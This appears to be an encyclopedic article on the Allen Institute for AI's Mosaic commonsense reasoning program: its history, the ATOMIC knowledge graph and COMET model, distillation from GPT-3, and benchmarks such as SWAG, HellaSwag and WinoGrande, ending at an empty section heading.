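# Mosaic: the Allen Institute for AI's commonsense reasoning program

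## What Mosaic was and the problem it took on

Mosaic was a research program at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) that aimed to give computers common sense. The Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen set up the institute, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle, in 2014. Yejin Choi, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, led Mosaic from 2018 until she left the institute in 2024. Her field is natural language processing, the branch of AI concerned with human language. Her team collected everyday knowledge in a database called ATOMIC, trained a model called COMET to extend it, and published a series of tests of commonsense reasoning.

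### Why common sense is hard to learn from text

Common sense here means the practical knowledge and reasoning about everyday people, objects and events that most people share but rarely state. For example, Choi told Birchard (2019), in the interview *How to Advance Commonsense Artificial Intelligence*, that anyone who forgets to close a fridge door can expect the food inside to spoil. In the launch announcement carried by PR Newswire (2018), Oren Etzioni, then Ai2's chief executive, gave two more examples: whether the socks you put in a drawer will still be there tomorrow, and how you can tell if a milk carton is full. He said no AI system then in use could reliably answer a broad range of such questions.

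Etzioni's best-known example is the question of whether an elephant would fit through a doorway, which he asked in an interview with Ford, in *The AI Paradox*. Most people can answer it at once, but it was difficult for machines of the time. Championship-level Go, which is very hard for people, had meanwhile become easy for machines. Yet AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's top player, could not identify Go as a board game.

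Part of the difficulty is that people rarely write down everyday facts. Choi pointed out to Birchard that a bicycle lock is better than a teddy bear for breaking a window. Nobody bothers to write that bicycle locks are harder and heavier than teddy bears. A program that learns from patterns in text therefore encounters such facts far less often than encyclopedic ones, such as that Washington is in the United States.

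Choi described a partial way around the problem in Axios' *Yejin Choi*, an interview from March 2018. People seldom write that their house is bigger than they are, but they do write that they entered or left it, and a program that gathers enough of these sentences can infer the relative sizes. How much a program could infer this way was an open question in 2018, and much of the later argument about Mosaic depends on the answer. If a model can recover most unstated knowledge from ordinary text, a bigger model with more text should acquire common sense without anyone having to write it down.

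### Language models and knowledge graphs

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next word of a text (strictly the next token, which may be only a piece of a word). In a conversation published by Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), Etzioni described this as calculating how probable it is, given the words so far, that the next one is "architecture", "elephant" or "the". To write, the model picks a word, adds it to the text and predicts again. Pretraining is the first round of training, on a large body of general text. Fine-tuning is further training of the same network on a smaller dataset for a particular job, such as answering multiple-choice questions.

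Knowledge graphs, an older tool, store facts as items joined by labelled relations. In *ConceptNet 5.5*, Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016) write the fact that a dog has a tail as (dog, HasA, tail), a tuple of subject, relation and object. A program can look up a tuple or follow a chain of them. For example, it can connect a car to the need for a license through (car, UsedFor, driving), a link between "driving" and "drive", and (drive, HasPrerequisite, have license). The graph by itself can't provide an answer if nobody has entered the necessary tuple.

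### Cyc and ConceptNet

Two earlier projects had tried to give machines common sense on a large scale. The first was Cyc, which the computer scientist Douglas Lenat began in 1984 and later continued at his company, Cycorp. Stanford Magazine's *Wise Up, Dumb Machine* (2002) gives an example of the knowledge Lenat found missing from computers: you will get wet if you go out in the rain.

Cyc's staff wrote such knowledge by hand as formulas in logic. One rule states that every chordate (the group of animals that includes all vertebrates) has a mother that is a female animal. Suppose the system also holds that dogs are chordates and that Rex is a dog. An inference engine, a program that draws conclusions from stored rules, can then deduce that Rex had a mother, although nobody entered that fact. The work was slow and expensive, taking about $60 million and 600 person-years by 2002. By 2017, Cyc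 held about 24.5 million rules and facts.

Etzioni agreed with Ford that Cyc was very labor-intensive and eventually unwieldy, and said that it was still a struggle after 35 years for those reasons. He also thought its builders had started in the wrong place. They assembled a repository of knowledge and put logical reasoning on top, but had no agreed test of common sense, so they could not measure their progress by experiment.

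In *The Curious Case of Commonsense Intelligence*, Choi (2022) argued that formal logic is poorly suited to everyday inferences, which are guesses that new information can overturn. Her example is a drawing of two monsters running through a tunnel. Viewers conclude at once that the one behind is hostile and the one in front is afraid, but they change their minds if they learn that the two are practicing a dance. A system that accepts only guaranteed conclusions would make few such inferences. Choi also argued that formal logic needs someone to supply the concepts and rules in advance, and that the sets scientists build by hand have repeatedly been too narrow. Attaching probabilities to the rules does not help, because the system still covers the same small set of concepts.

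The point about scale is the stronger of the two. Cyc divides its knowledge into contexts that must each be internally consistent but can contradict one another, so its logic is less rigid than the monster example suggests. But people still had to write most of those millions of entries.

Cyc's defenders made a case for hand-coded knowledge that Ai2's criticism did not address. In MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016), Lenat said that a program that excels at Go is very different from one whose conversation leads you to decisions involving human life. He believed that machine learning would stay flawed without some hand-coded knowledge. In *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI*, Lenat and Marcus (2023) argued that an inference engine can show every step of its reasoning and the origin of each fact it used, so a person can audit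 the result. They proposed combining this approach with machine learning.

ConceptNet, by contrast, drew at first on facts written by volunteers. It grew out of Open Mind Common Sense, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology project that began in 1999 and gathered more than a million English facts from over 15,000 people on the web. The volunteers wrote ordinary sentences, and ConceptNet turned these into a graph whose items are everyday words and phrases. These items can be ambiguous, since the English word "lead" is a single item whatever its meaning. Version 5.5 had over 21 million links between more than 8 million items, with a core set of 36 relations. Those totals somewhat overstate how much common sense it held, because 18.1 million of the links came from Wiktionary, an online dictionary.

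Even so, the graph contained information that the systems of the day had not learned from large amounts of text. Speer and colleagues started from word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers so that words with related meanings lie close together. Earlier researchers had computed these from as many as 840 billion words of text. Speer's team adjusted the numbers to move words linked in the graph closer together while keeping each word near its original position. On analogy questions in the style of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, the combined system scored 56.1%, ahead of other embedding systems and slightly below the average human test-taker. Mosaic would also combine written-down knowledge with learning from text, expecting the two to work better together, but it would use much more powerful language models.

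### From Project Alexandria to Mosaic

On February 28, 2018, Paul Allen committed $125 million to Ai2 over three years. The money paid for the institute's existing projects as well as a new one on common sense, Project Alexandria, named after the ancient library. The announcement gave no separate budget for Alexandria, so GeekWire's description of the initiative as "backed by $125 million" may overstate its funding. Allen recalled that early AI researchers had put great effort into common sense before the work stalled. Gary Marcus, the psychologist who later wrote with Lenat in Cyc's defense, welcomed the project in the same announcement and said there had been only one serious large-scale effort before it, more than three decades earlier.

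Ai2's own projects gave it another reason to work on common sense. Its Aristo and Euclid projects built programs to take school tests in science and mathematics, and Etzioni told Ford that although these were the best in the field, they earned "something like a D" on a full test. Representing photosynthesis at a sixth-grade level was easy. It was harder to answer whether a plant's leaves will grow faster if you move the plant from a dark room to a spot nearer the window, because the program has to know that there is more light near a window, which the question does not mention. Alexandria was to draw on both projects, and on Ai2's computer vision work, to create a single source of knowledge for future AI systems.

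Ai2 hired Choi to run Mosaic, and she kept her post at the university. She told GeekWire that existing machine learning produced systems that specialized in one task, such as speech recognition or translation, and whose knowledge did not carry over to other tasks. She wanted representations of common sense that many systems could share. By her account, researchers who wanted the mainstream to take them seriously had avoided the word "commonsense" until a few years earlier. In Stanford HAI's *Yejin Choi* (2025), she explained that earlier attempts had failed but another could turn out differently because researchers now had far more data and computing power.

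The project's name changed early on. Ford and Etzioni used both names in a single interview, and Birchard called it MOSAIC in June 2019. *Giving AI common sense* (Mols, 2020) dates the start of "project Mosaic" to 2018. No source explains why Ai2 dropped the first name.

### The test before the system

According to Etzioni, the main difference from Cyc was the order of work. Ai2 would first define a benchmark, a fixed set of questions with an agreed way of scoring, that could assess any program's common sense. It would then build programs and test each attempt against the benchmark. Etzioni compared the idea to the Turing test. Ai2 already worked this way on Aristo and Euclid, which had both started from existing exams. No exam existed for common sense, and Etzioni admitted that writing one was "not a trivial undertaking".

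Choi described the same sequence to Axios. The short-term goal was to create a benchmark dataset, and the next was to acquire knowledge "good enough to do well" on it. The announcement had also listed two further steps: new ways of collecting commonsense knowledge from large numbers of people, and applications of this knowledge, ranging from machine reading to robot vision.

The plan answered the complaint that nobody could tell whether Cyc was getting better, but it relied heavily on the tests. Measuring common sense was at least as hard for Ai2 as the engineering, because a program can do well on a set of questions by exploiting patterns in how people wrote them. A rising score is then weak evidence of common sense.

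### Etzioni's claims about safety and emergence

When the project began, Etzioni claimed that common sense would make AI safer for humans, as Boyle reported in *Will common-sense AI keep us safer?* Choi similarly told Birchard that people need common sense to live with each other in a reasonable and safe way. The idea is plausible, because a machine that acts in a home or a hospital needs to know many things that its instructions leave out. Etzioni's example of narrow AI was a program that plays Go very well but does not notice that the room is on fire. In 2018, however, the safety claim was a reason for doing the research, and no experiment supported it. Etzioni also told Ford that many worries about AI are really worries about autonomy, meaning how much a system does without a person's approval. Common sense does not resolve those worries, since a system may understand everyday life well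 and still have more freedom to act than anyone should give it.

Etzioni also doubted that common sense would emerge by itself from deep learning, the training of large neural networks on large amounts of data. Ford put to him the view that it would, given enough data and better learning methods. Etzioni replied that there was "no data to support these claims", and that he would be very excited if such data appeared. He also argued more generally that neural networks are statistical models that multiply and add tables of numbers, which he considered a long way from anything in which common sense could emerge.

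The statement about data was fair, and researchers could test it against each larger language model that followed. The argument from arithmetic is much weaker because the same description fits networks that were already translating languages and recognizing speech, so it cannot show which abilities are out of reach.

### What became of the program

By October 2022 Choi was Ai2's Senior Director of Common Sense Intelligence, according to its announcement of her MacArthur Fellowship (AI2, 2022). The program had broadened by then and continued to do so. Ai2's list of Mosaic projects includes work on conversation, offensive language, a billion-scale collection of images with text, and what large language models cannot do. The team was still working on commonsense models in December 2023, when *NovaCOMET* (West, Le Bras et al., 2023) presented a late descendant of COMET. All eleven authors, including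 Choi, listed Ai2 as an affiliation.

In 2024 Choi left both Ai2 and the university. When GeekWire asked what her departure meant for the Mosaic team, Ai2's representative did not answer. Choi joined the chip company Nvidia as a senior director, according to her web page. Stanford announced her appointment as a professor in January 2025.

In 2026 Choi and Carlos Guestrin, another Stanford professor, founded Noeri, which announced $110 million in funding on November 16 (Dina, 2026, *Noeri raises $110m from Menlo and Nvidia for self-improving AI*). The company builds AI for businesses and scientific research that keeps improving while in use, with a person approving each change. Common sense appears on the company's website, *The plural of intelligence*, only as an early stage of Choi's career, but the founding team includes Ximing Lu, who co-wrote NovaCOMET, and three other researchers who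 had published with Choi: Jaehun Jung, Jiacheng Liu and Prithviraj Ammanabrolu.

Others stayed at Ai2, at least for a time. Nouha Dziri, a frequent co-author of Choi's, was the institute's safety lead in April 2025, according to the Singapore Conference on AI's *Nouha Dziri* (2025). The linguist Jena Hwang's undated personal page still lists Hwang as a research scientist on the Mosaic team.

It is unclear whether Ai2 still runs Mosaic, and no source documents an end date. The program's home page, Ai2's *Research Projects*, describes the team in the present tense, but the page may be out of date. After several researchers left for Microsoft, an Ai2 spokesperson said that the institute was focused on a fully open AI ecosystem and on AI for health, science and environmental research, and did not mention common sense. Hall of Technologie's *Microsoft adds more former Ai2 researchers, bolstering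 its Superintelligence team* reproduced the statement in May 2026. Mosaic most likely wound down as a separate program some time after Choi left, without an announcement.

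## ATOMIC and COMET: writing common sense down and teaching it to a model

Mosaic's first large resource was ATOMIC, a knowledge graph about everyday events. It covers what most people would infer on hearing that something happened, such as why the person did it and how everyone involved is likely to feel, whereas ConceptNet mostly covers what things are and what people use them for. Sap, Le Bras and colleagues (*ATOMIC*, 2018) paid people to write these inferences down instead of extracting them from existing text, because writers leave so many of them out.

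### Building the graph

The team started from 24,313 short phrases describing events, collected from stories, books, counts of common word sequences and a list of idioms. They replaced people with variables such as PersonX and PersonY. If a detail rarely appeared with its verb, they replaced it with a blank so that one entry could cover many situations. When a phrase mentioned more than one person, three workers decided who was who, because PersonX breaking PersonY's arm is a different event from PersonX breaking their own.

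Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, then answered questions about each event in their own words. Up to three workers answered each question, and each could give up to four answers. Sap and colleagues chose free text because a long list of fixed categories would have taken workers time to learn and limited what they could express.

The questions correspond to nine relations. A relation whose name starts with "x" concerns PersonX, and one that starts with "o" concerns other people. The first six rows of the table use the event "PersonX makes PersonY's coffee". The published sample for that event covers only those six relations, so the last three rows use "PersonX pays PersonY a compliment".

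| Relation | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| xIntent | Why did PersonX do it? | PersonX wanted to be helpful |
| xNeed | What did PersonX need to do first? | Put the coffee in the filter |
| xAttr | How would people describe PersonX? | Helpful; deferential |
| xEffect | What happens to PersonX as a result? | PersonX gets thanked |
| xWant | What does PersonX want to do next? | Add cream and sugar |
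| oReact | How do others feel? | Appreciative; grateful |
| xReact | How does PersonX feel? | Good |
| oEffect | What happens to others as a result? | PersonY smiles |
| oWant | What do others want to do next? | Compliment PersonX back |

Each answer becomes the object of a tuple, as in (PersonX makes PersonY's coffee, xIntent, to be helpful). These inferences are likely but not certain, since some coffee needs no filter and PersonX may be acting out of habit. One event in ATOMIC can have several possible motives that would not all hold at once, which avoids the rigidity that Choi criticized in formal logic.

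The finished graph had 877,108 tuples. Other workers checked a sample and judged 86.2% of the annotations valid. The share ranged from 78.4% for xAttr to 95.2% for xReact, perhaps because people agree more easily on how someone feels than on what sort of person they are. Later work used the 86.2% figure as the human standard, so a model could meet it even if raters rejected about one in seven of its answers.

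### Training a language model on the tuples

To cover events missing from ATOMIC, *COMET* (Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) fine-tuned GPT, an early pretrained language model from OpenAI, on about 710,000 of the graph's tuples. The model receives a subject and a relation and learns to write the object. Researchers call the result a knowledge model. Because the subject is ordinary text, a user can type in any event.

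Training works by reducing a number called the loss. For a subject *s*, a relation *r* and an object consisting of the tokens *o*₁ to *o*ₙ, the loss is:

L = −[log P(*o*₁ | *s*, *r*) + log P(*o*₂ | *s*, *r*, *o*₁) + … + log P(*o*ₙ | *s*, *r*, *o*₁, …, *o*ₙ₋₁)]

Each P is the probability the model assigns to the correct next token, given everything before it. Suppose the object is "to be helpful" and the model assigns its three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The whole phrase then has a probability of 0.02, and the loss, using natural logarithms, is about 3.9. If training raises the last probability to 0.5, the loss falls to about 2.3.

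The sum covers only the object's tokens, so the model is trained to produce an answer given an event and a question. Every probability in the sum depends on the subject and relation, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

Bosselut and colleagues tested COMET on events that were not in its training data. The model produced ten answers for each relation for each of 100 events, and five workers rated each answer. The workers judged 56.45% of the answers plausible. The best of Sap and colleagues' models, which used an older type of neural network, had scored 47.93%.

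Producing ten candidates is a hard test because the right answer to some questions is "none", which can appear only once in the list, so the other nine candidates count as errors. Bosselut and colleagues also tried greedy decoding, in which the model gives a single answer by taking the most probable token at each step. Human-judged precision, the share of answers that raters accept, rose to 77.53%, compared with 86.18% for the human-written tuples.

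To see what pretraining contributed, the team trained the same network on ATOMIC from scratch. This version scored 49.50% over ten candidates, so pretraining added about seven points. On an automatic measure of word overlap, the pretrained model did nearly as well with a tenth of the tuples as the unpretrained model did with all of them.

A second version of COMET, trained on ConceptNet, shows more clearly where the knowledge came from. The only training tuple about mangoes recorded that people use them for salsa. Yet the pretrained model produced (mango, IsA, fruit), while the model without pretraining produced (mango, IsA, spice). The pretrained model must have learned from general text that mangoes are fruit. On ATOMIC, however, pretraining helped only modestly, and the experiment can't distinguish between what the model learned from text and what it learned from the tuples.

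### Kindling, logs and matches

The best-known test of COMET was improvised. According to Quanta Magazine's *Common Sense Comes Closer to Computers* (2020), one evening in October 2019 Gary Marcus gave GPT-2, the successor to the model inside COMET, a sentence to complete about what you typically start when you stack kindling and logs in a fireplace and then drop matches. GPT-2 completed it with "ick" and, on another attempt, an "irc channel full of people".

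Choi saw his post shortly before her talk on COMET. She typed "Gary stacks kindling and logs and drops some matches" into COMET and asked for Gary's reasons. It gave ten answers. The first two were "wanted to start a fire" and "to make a fire", but some of the others made no sense.

The exchange showed that COMET could handle an event someone had just made up, but the two systems did not face the same task. GPT-2 had to continue a sentence, while COMET received a relation specifying a motive, after training on many thousands of examples of motives. Marcus told Quanta Magazine that COMET did a decent job of guessing but not "in a consistent way". Choi agreed that it relied on "surface patterns" in its training data, and said the remedy was to supply more informative patterns.

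Wang, Wu and colleagues, researchers outside Ai2, checked 900 of COMET's answers on ATOMIC in *Commonsense Knowledge Graph Reasoning by Selection or Generation?* (2020). They found that 868 of them (96.44%) already appeared as objects in the training set, and the other 32 had close equivalents there. Every test event was new, so COMET still had to find a phrase that fitted it rather than just look up an entry. But the result weakens the claim that COMET produces novel knowledge, because usually only the pairing of event and answer was new.

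Wang, Ilievski and colleagues at the University of Southern California found a similar limit with a larger model, GPT2-XL, in *Do Language Models Perform Generalizable Commonsense Inference?* (2021). They fine-tuned it on ATOMIC, ConceptNet and a graph of scientific facts. The model did well on unfamiliar subjects but less well when the correct object was missing from the training data. Training on two of the graphs also did not help it with the third. Some general common sense should have carried over if the model had learned it, so fine-tuning probably taught it mainly how each graph's relations work.

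Nguyen and Razniewski (2021), in *Materialized Knowledge Bases from Commonsense Transformers*, applied COMET's method to graphs about objects and concepts instead of ATOMIC. They checked the output against a list of facts people had written about everyday things. A GPT2-XL model trained on ConceptNet covered 7.3% of the list, compared with 1.7% for ConceptNet itself, but raters considered 66.6% of the model's statements typically true, compared with 93.6% of ConceptNet's. The model's first answer for a bike was that it has four wheels, and its next few answers included two, three and twelve. The method can add many statements that the original graph lacks, but people need to check them.

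### ATOMIC 2020 and the comparison with GPT-3

By 2020 some researchers had concluded that language models held enough common sense to make knowledge graphs unnecessary. In *(COMET-)ATOMIC 2020*, Hwang, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2020) doubted this but accepted that no hand-built graph would cover every situation. They proposed judging a graph by how well a language model can learn from it.

Their new graph, ATOMIC 2020, had 1.33 million tuples and 23 relations. They kept the original nine relations and added others about physical objects and the order of events, favoring knowledge that language models expressed poorly. One large addition, ObjectUse, records what people can do with an object, such as using a popcorn bucket to hold popcorn or as a hat at a costume party. Another, HinderedBy, records what might prevent an event, such as an allergy that stops someone from adopting a cat. Raters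 accepted 91.3% of a sample of the tuples.

Hwang and colleagues fine-tuned BART, a language model with about 400 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), on this graph. Raters accepted 84.5% of its answers about unseen subjects, compared with 73.0% of the answers from GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model at the time, which had 175 billion parameters. The team concluded that high-quality written knowledge was still valuable even when very large models were available.

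BART had trained on a large set of tuples in exactly the format of the test, while GPT-3 had only a few examples in its prompt. The result was useful for choosing a system for this job in 2020, but it does not show that GPT-3 had less common sense. The starting model also mattered, since GPT2-XL, fine-tuned on the same graph, scored 72.5%, slightly below GPT-3.

A later Ai2 paper, *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models* (Da, Le Bras and colleagues, 2021), made a more equal comparison by giving each model only three examples per relation. GPT-3, with the examples in its prompt, scored 71.7%. The 11-billion-parameter T5, fine-tuned on the same number of examples, scored 75.7%. The fine-tuned model's lead shrank from about twelve points to four. Neither team fine-tuned GPT-3, so the experiments can't fully separate the effect of fine-tuning from differences between the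 models.

GPT-3 scored only 39.9% without any examples, and three examples for each of 23 relations raised its score by more than 30 points. Those 69 tuples can hold very little common sense. Da and colleagues argued that models learn most of the knowledge in pretraining and that fine-tuning teaches them an "interface" to it, meaning a way of expressing it on request.

They also compared T5's parameters before and after fine-tuning. The largest changes were in the attention layers, which combine information from different words. The feed-forward layers, which earlier research had linked to stored knowledge, changed little. This evidence is only suggestive, but it is consistent with the scores. A model that does badly when asked directly may still have the knowledge, so such failures are weak evidence that larger models lack common sense.

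### GPT-3 as the author

Researchers could have a large model write the graph if it already contained the knowledge. West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) did this with GPT-3 in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*. In ordinary knowledge distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate the probabilities that a large "teacher" model assigns to possible answers. In the symbolic version, the teacher produces text, which people can read and filter before the student learns from it.

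The process had four steps:

1. GPT-3 wrote 165,000 events, following examples from ATOMIC 2020.
2. Curie, a smaller version of GPT-3, wrote ten inferences for each event under each of seven relations. The prompts put the relations into words, so an answer for xNeed began "For this to happen". After removing duplicates, the team had 6.46 million tuples, which they named ATOMIC10x.
3. People judged 10,000 of the tuples, and a small language model learned from their verdicts to predict which others a person would reject. The team used this model, called the critic, as a filter. One kind of error it screened out was the inference that X cannot find his shirt and is therefore wearing a shirt.
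4. The team fine-tuned GPT2-XL, the student, on the tuples that remained.

The next table compares GPT-3's tuples with the human-written ones for the same seven relations. The last column gives the human-judged precision of a GPT2-XL model after training on each set.

| Source of the tuples | Number | Accepted by raters | Precision of the trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (ATOMIC 2020) | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 81.5% |
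| GPT-3, no filter | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 78.4% |
| GPT-3, moderate filter | 4.4 million | 91.5% | 82.9% |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 87.5% |

After strict filtering, the machine-written graph was four times as large as the human-written one and more accurate. Generating it cost about $6,000, compared with an estimated $40,000 for crowd workers. Filtering also made the statements more varied, raising the share of tuples with clearly distinct wording from 68% to 80%.

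The student models also beat their teacher, GPT-3, which scored 73.3% on the same test. *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation* suggests that the process removed some of GPT-3's mistakes and that a specialized model had an advantage over a general one. GPT-3's score comes from the same procedure that produced the tuples, so it apparently reflects Curie, not the largest GPT-3 model. The team also left GPT-3 combined with the critic out of the comparison, because the critic might reject every answer to a question. It is fairer to say that a small model trained on filtered answers outperformed GPT-3 without the filter.

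People wrote the knowledge in ATOMIC and a model learned it, whereas a large model wrote the knowledge in ATOMIC10x and people supplied examples and judged a small sample of the output. Sap and colleagues had hired workers because they expected ordinary text to leave such knowledge out, yet a model trained mainly on ordinary text could produce it in bulk. This largely answers a question that was open in 2018, of how much unstated knowledge a program could recover from what people write. It could recover a lot, but not reliably, since raters accepted fewer than four-fifths of the unfiltered tuples. The test also covered only seven relations, mostly about people's motives and reactions, and left out physical common sense.

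NovaCOMET extended the same approach in 2023. West and colleagues replaced the fixed relations with ordinary questions, so each entry had a situation, a question and an answer. Two OpenAI models wrote 2.18 million entries for about $400. During training, the team hid random parts of the entries, so NovaCOMET learned to fill in a missing situation or question as well as an answer.

Raters graded how plausible each answer was, and the team converted the grades to a scale from 0 to 1. On prompts from ATOMIC 2020, NovaCOMET scored about 0.85 to 0.86, depending on the version. Flan-T5, a general-purpose model of the same size, scored about 0.76. The raters saw only 100 examples per system, and the comparison did not include answers from GPT-4 or from the models that had written the training data. Training on explicit knowledge helped a model of this size, but the experiment is not evidence that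 such a model would match the largest ones.

### What the resources are still good for

Other researchers used COMET to supply inferences that their own systems could not make. *Commonsense Reasoning for Conversational AI* (2023) describes programs that used it to classify emotions in a conversation, find the remark that caused an emotion, and summarize dialogue. Hwang and colleagues also mention its use in a therapy chatbot and in generating story plots.

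It is unclear how widely researchers use the graphs and models in 2025 and 2026. The case for a separate model that supplies everyday inferences is weaker than it was in 2019, because a developer with access to a general model can get those inferences directly from it. General models were already generating NovaCOMET's training data in 2023, for about a fiftieth of a cent per entry.

The graphs remain useful for work that needs open data. Researchers can find and correct errors and bias in them, and use them to train a small model that they can run and study themselves. West and colleagues gave this as a main reason for building NovaCOMET. The companies behind the strongest models did not disclose their training data, so outsiders could not tell whether a model scored well on a commonsense test because it had already seen the questions.

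## Mosaic's commonsense benchmarks and what happened to them

Ai2 had planned to write a test of common sense before building a system to pass it. From 2018, Choi and her colleagues published several such tests, most of them multiple choice. The model reads a short description of a situation and picks the best of two to four answers. A computer can mark thousands of answers at once, and a model that only guesses on four-option questions will score about 25%.

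The weakness of this format is its wrong answers. People who write thousands of them fall into habits, such as making them shorter than the right ones or favoring certain words, and computer programs that generate them leave patterns too. Researchers call these patterns annotation artifacts. A model can learn them from the training questions instead of learning about the situations the questions describe.

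### SWAG and adversarial filtering

Zellers, Bisk and colleagues (2018), in *SWAG*, tried to remove these traces with adversarial filtering, which uses models to find the wrong answers that are easy to spot and replaces them. Their questions come from captions of consecutive moments in YouTube clips and films. One begins "On stage, a woman takes a seat at the piano. She", and the correct ending is the real next caption, "nervously sets her fingers on the keys". The team produced the wrong endings as follows:

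1. A language model trained on video captions wrote 1,023 possible endings for each question. One for the piano question was "is in the crowd, watching the dancers".
2. The team assigned nine of these endings to each question. They then trained a detector on a random 80% of the questions to tell real endings from machine-written ones. The detector used only features of style, such as an ending's length, its common words and how predictable it was.
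3. On the remaining 20%, the team looked for wrong endings that the detector rated below the real one. They swapped up to two per question for endings from the pool that the detector found more convincing. The ending about the dancers survived this stage.
4. They made a new random split, trained the detector again and repeated the process until its accuracy stopped falling. It dropped from about 60% to near chance.

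Crowd workers then compared the real ending with five of the survivors, and the team dropped any that the workers called gibberish or ranked best. This check is necessary because the filter keeps any ending that fools the detector, including sensible ones.

SWAG has about 113,000 questions. The majority vote of five workers was right on 88 of 100 sampled questions, while the best model scored 59.2% on the test. But a model given only the endings still scored about 43%. The filter had weakened the traces without removing them, and Zellers and colleagues acknowledged that subtle ones probably remained.

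### BERT and HellaSwag

BERT, a pretrained language model from Google, soon scored over 86% on SWAG after fine-tuning on its training questions. *HellaSwag* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) investigated how BERT did this. Its score fell from 86.7% to 74.8% when it was given only the endings, without the situation. Keeping the situation but scrambling the words inside each ending lowered its score by less than ten points. With the situation removed and the endings scrambled, BERT still scored 60.4%, slightly more than the best earlier model had scored on intact questions.

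The HellaSwag paper concluded that BERT had mostly learned the style of the SWAG dataset. The evidence supports this for most of BERT's score, but not all of it. BERT scored twelve points higher when it could read the situation than when it saw only the possible endings. It also passed the earlier record after training on only 64 questions, so pretraining had given it something useful.

The traces came from the weak language model that had generated SWAG's wrong endings. When the team used BERT as the detector, filtering never pushed its accuracy on those endings below about 75%. When GPT generated the endings instead, BERT's accuracy fell below 30%. Adversarial filtering therefore depends on a generator good enough to fool the detector.

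HellaSwag used GPT to write wrong endings and BERT to detect them. It kept some of the video captions and added how-to articles from WikiHow, with two-sentence endings. At that length, GPT made mistakes that people noticed and BERT often missed. The test had 70,000 questions. People scored 95.6%, and the largest version of BERT scored 47.3%.

That low score was partly due to the team selecting endings that BERT got wrong, but other models also did badly. The best model from the SWAG paper dropped from 59% on SWAG to 33% on HellaSwag. BERT trained on SWAG scored only 34.6% on HellaSwag. Since both tests ask what happens next, this suggests that much of what it had learned applied only to SWAG.

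The video questions again relied heavily on human review. At first, people could pick the real ending for only 60% of them. Workers flagged wrong endings that sounded realistic, the team replaced them, and the figure rose to 94%. Zellers and colleagues argued that researchers should keep rebuilding tests in this way as models improve, and should call the task solved only when nobody can build a new version that is hard for machines and easy for people.

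### WinoGrande

WinoGrande is based on an older kind of question, the Winograd schema. In "The trophy doesn't fit into the brown suitcase because it's too large," for example, the reader has to decide what "it" refers to. Replacing "large" with "small" changes the answer from the trophy to the suitcase. The two sentences are otherwise identical, so a program that relies on which words usually occur together should get one of them wrong.

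The original set of 273 schemas, written by experts, dates from 2011. By 2019 language models scored around 90% on a version of it. In *WinoGrande*, Sakaguchi, Le Bras and colleagues (2019) suspected that flaws in the questions explained part of this success. For example, one sentence in a similar dataset states that the lions ate the zebras because they are predators. A model can correctly link "they" to the lions just because "predators" appears near "lions" more often than near "zebras".

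The team paid crowd workers to write new pairs on a much larger scale. Each worker had to use a word from a randomly assigned WikiHow article, which made the topics more varied. The two sentences in each pair had to share at least 70% of their words. Three other workers checked every question, and about 53,000 of the 77,000 collected passed.

The next step was a filter called AfLite. Adversarial filtering writes new wrong answers, whereas AfLite deletes whole questions. The team first fine-tuned RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, on 6,000 questions, which they then discarded. They used it to turn each remaining question into an embedding, a list of numbers. Then they trained 64 very simple classifiers, each on a random 10,000 of the embeddings, and had each one predict the answers to the questions it had not seen. Each question received a score:

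score = number of correct predictions ÷ number of predictions

A question's score was the share of classifiers that answered it correctly, so if 45 out of 50 were right, it scored 0.9. These classifiers are too simple to reason about trophies and suitcases, so a high score suggests that the embedding contains clues to the answer. In each round the team removed up to 500 of the highest-scoring questions with scores of at least 0.75. They stopped when a round removed fewer than 500.

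In one deleted pair, William could climb only beginner walls while Jason climbed advanced ones, because "he" was very weak, or very strong. The negative word went with the less able climber. In a pair that survived, Robert woke at 9:00 and Samuel at 6:00, so "he" had less time, or more time, to get ready for school. A list of suspicious words would not have caught the pattern in the deleted pair. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020) reported that AfLite could also remove examples with misleading patterns nobody had identified beforehand.

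AfLite's filtering left 12,282 questions. The team released most of the deleted ones as extra training material, bringing the total to 43,972. People scored 94.0% on the test. RoBERTa scored 79.1% when its training data included the deleted questions, but did no better than chance when it trained only on questions that had passed the filter.

The filter also damaged the design, because it could delete one sentence of a pair and keep the other. A model can get a single sentence right by word association, and without the partner there is no second question to check for this. Sakaguchi and colleagues estimated that about a third of the remaining questions had lost their partner, while *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022) put the share at slightly more than half. The 2022 paper also objected that many of the filtered sentences were not true Winograd schemas.

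### Social IQa, PIQA and ART

Three other tests cover different parts of common sense. *Social IQA* (Sap, Rashkin and colleagues, 2019) introduced 38,000 questions about people's motives and reactions, based on the relations in ATOMIC. One asks why Jordan leaned towards Tracy to tell her a secret, and the answer is to make sure no one else could hear. The team used a simpler method to avoid telltale wrong answers, in which workers wrote the right answer to a different but related question and this became a wrong answer to the original. At release, models scored more than 20 points below people.

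PIQA tests knowledge of physical objects and how to use them. Each of its roughly 21,000 questions offers two solutions to a problem. *GPT-Neo for commonsense reasoning* (2022) records one about pizza sauce, where the right choice is to mix in extra paprika to brighten the flavor. *PIQA* (2019) presented the test as support for the view that a system can learn only so much about the world from language alone, and added that matching human scores by heavy fine-tuning on similar data would miss the point.

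ART tests abductive reasoning, which means finding the most likely explanation for an observation. The model reads the first and last sentences of a short story and chooses what happened in between. In a made-up example, Dana leaves home with a full cup of coffee and arrives at work in a stained shirt. A sudden stop on the bus explains the stain better than a quiet walk does. *Abductive Commonsense Reasoning* (2019) introduced the test, built from 20,000 stories, and reported accuracy of 68.9% for the best model and 91.4% for people.

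### How far the scores rose

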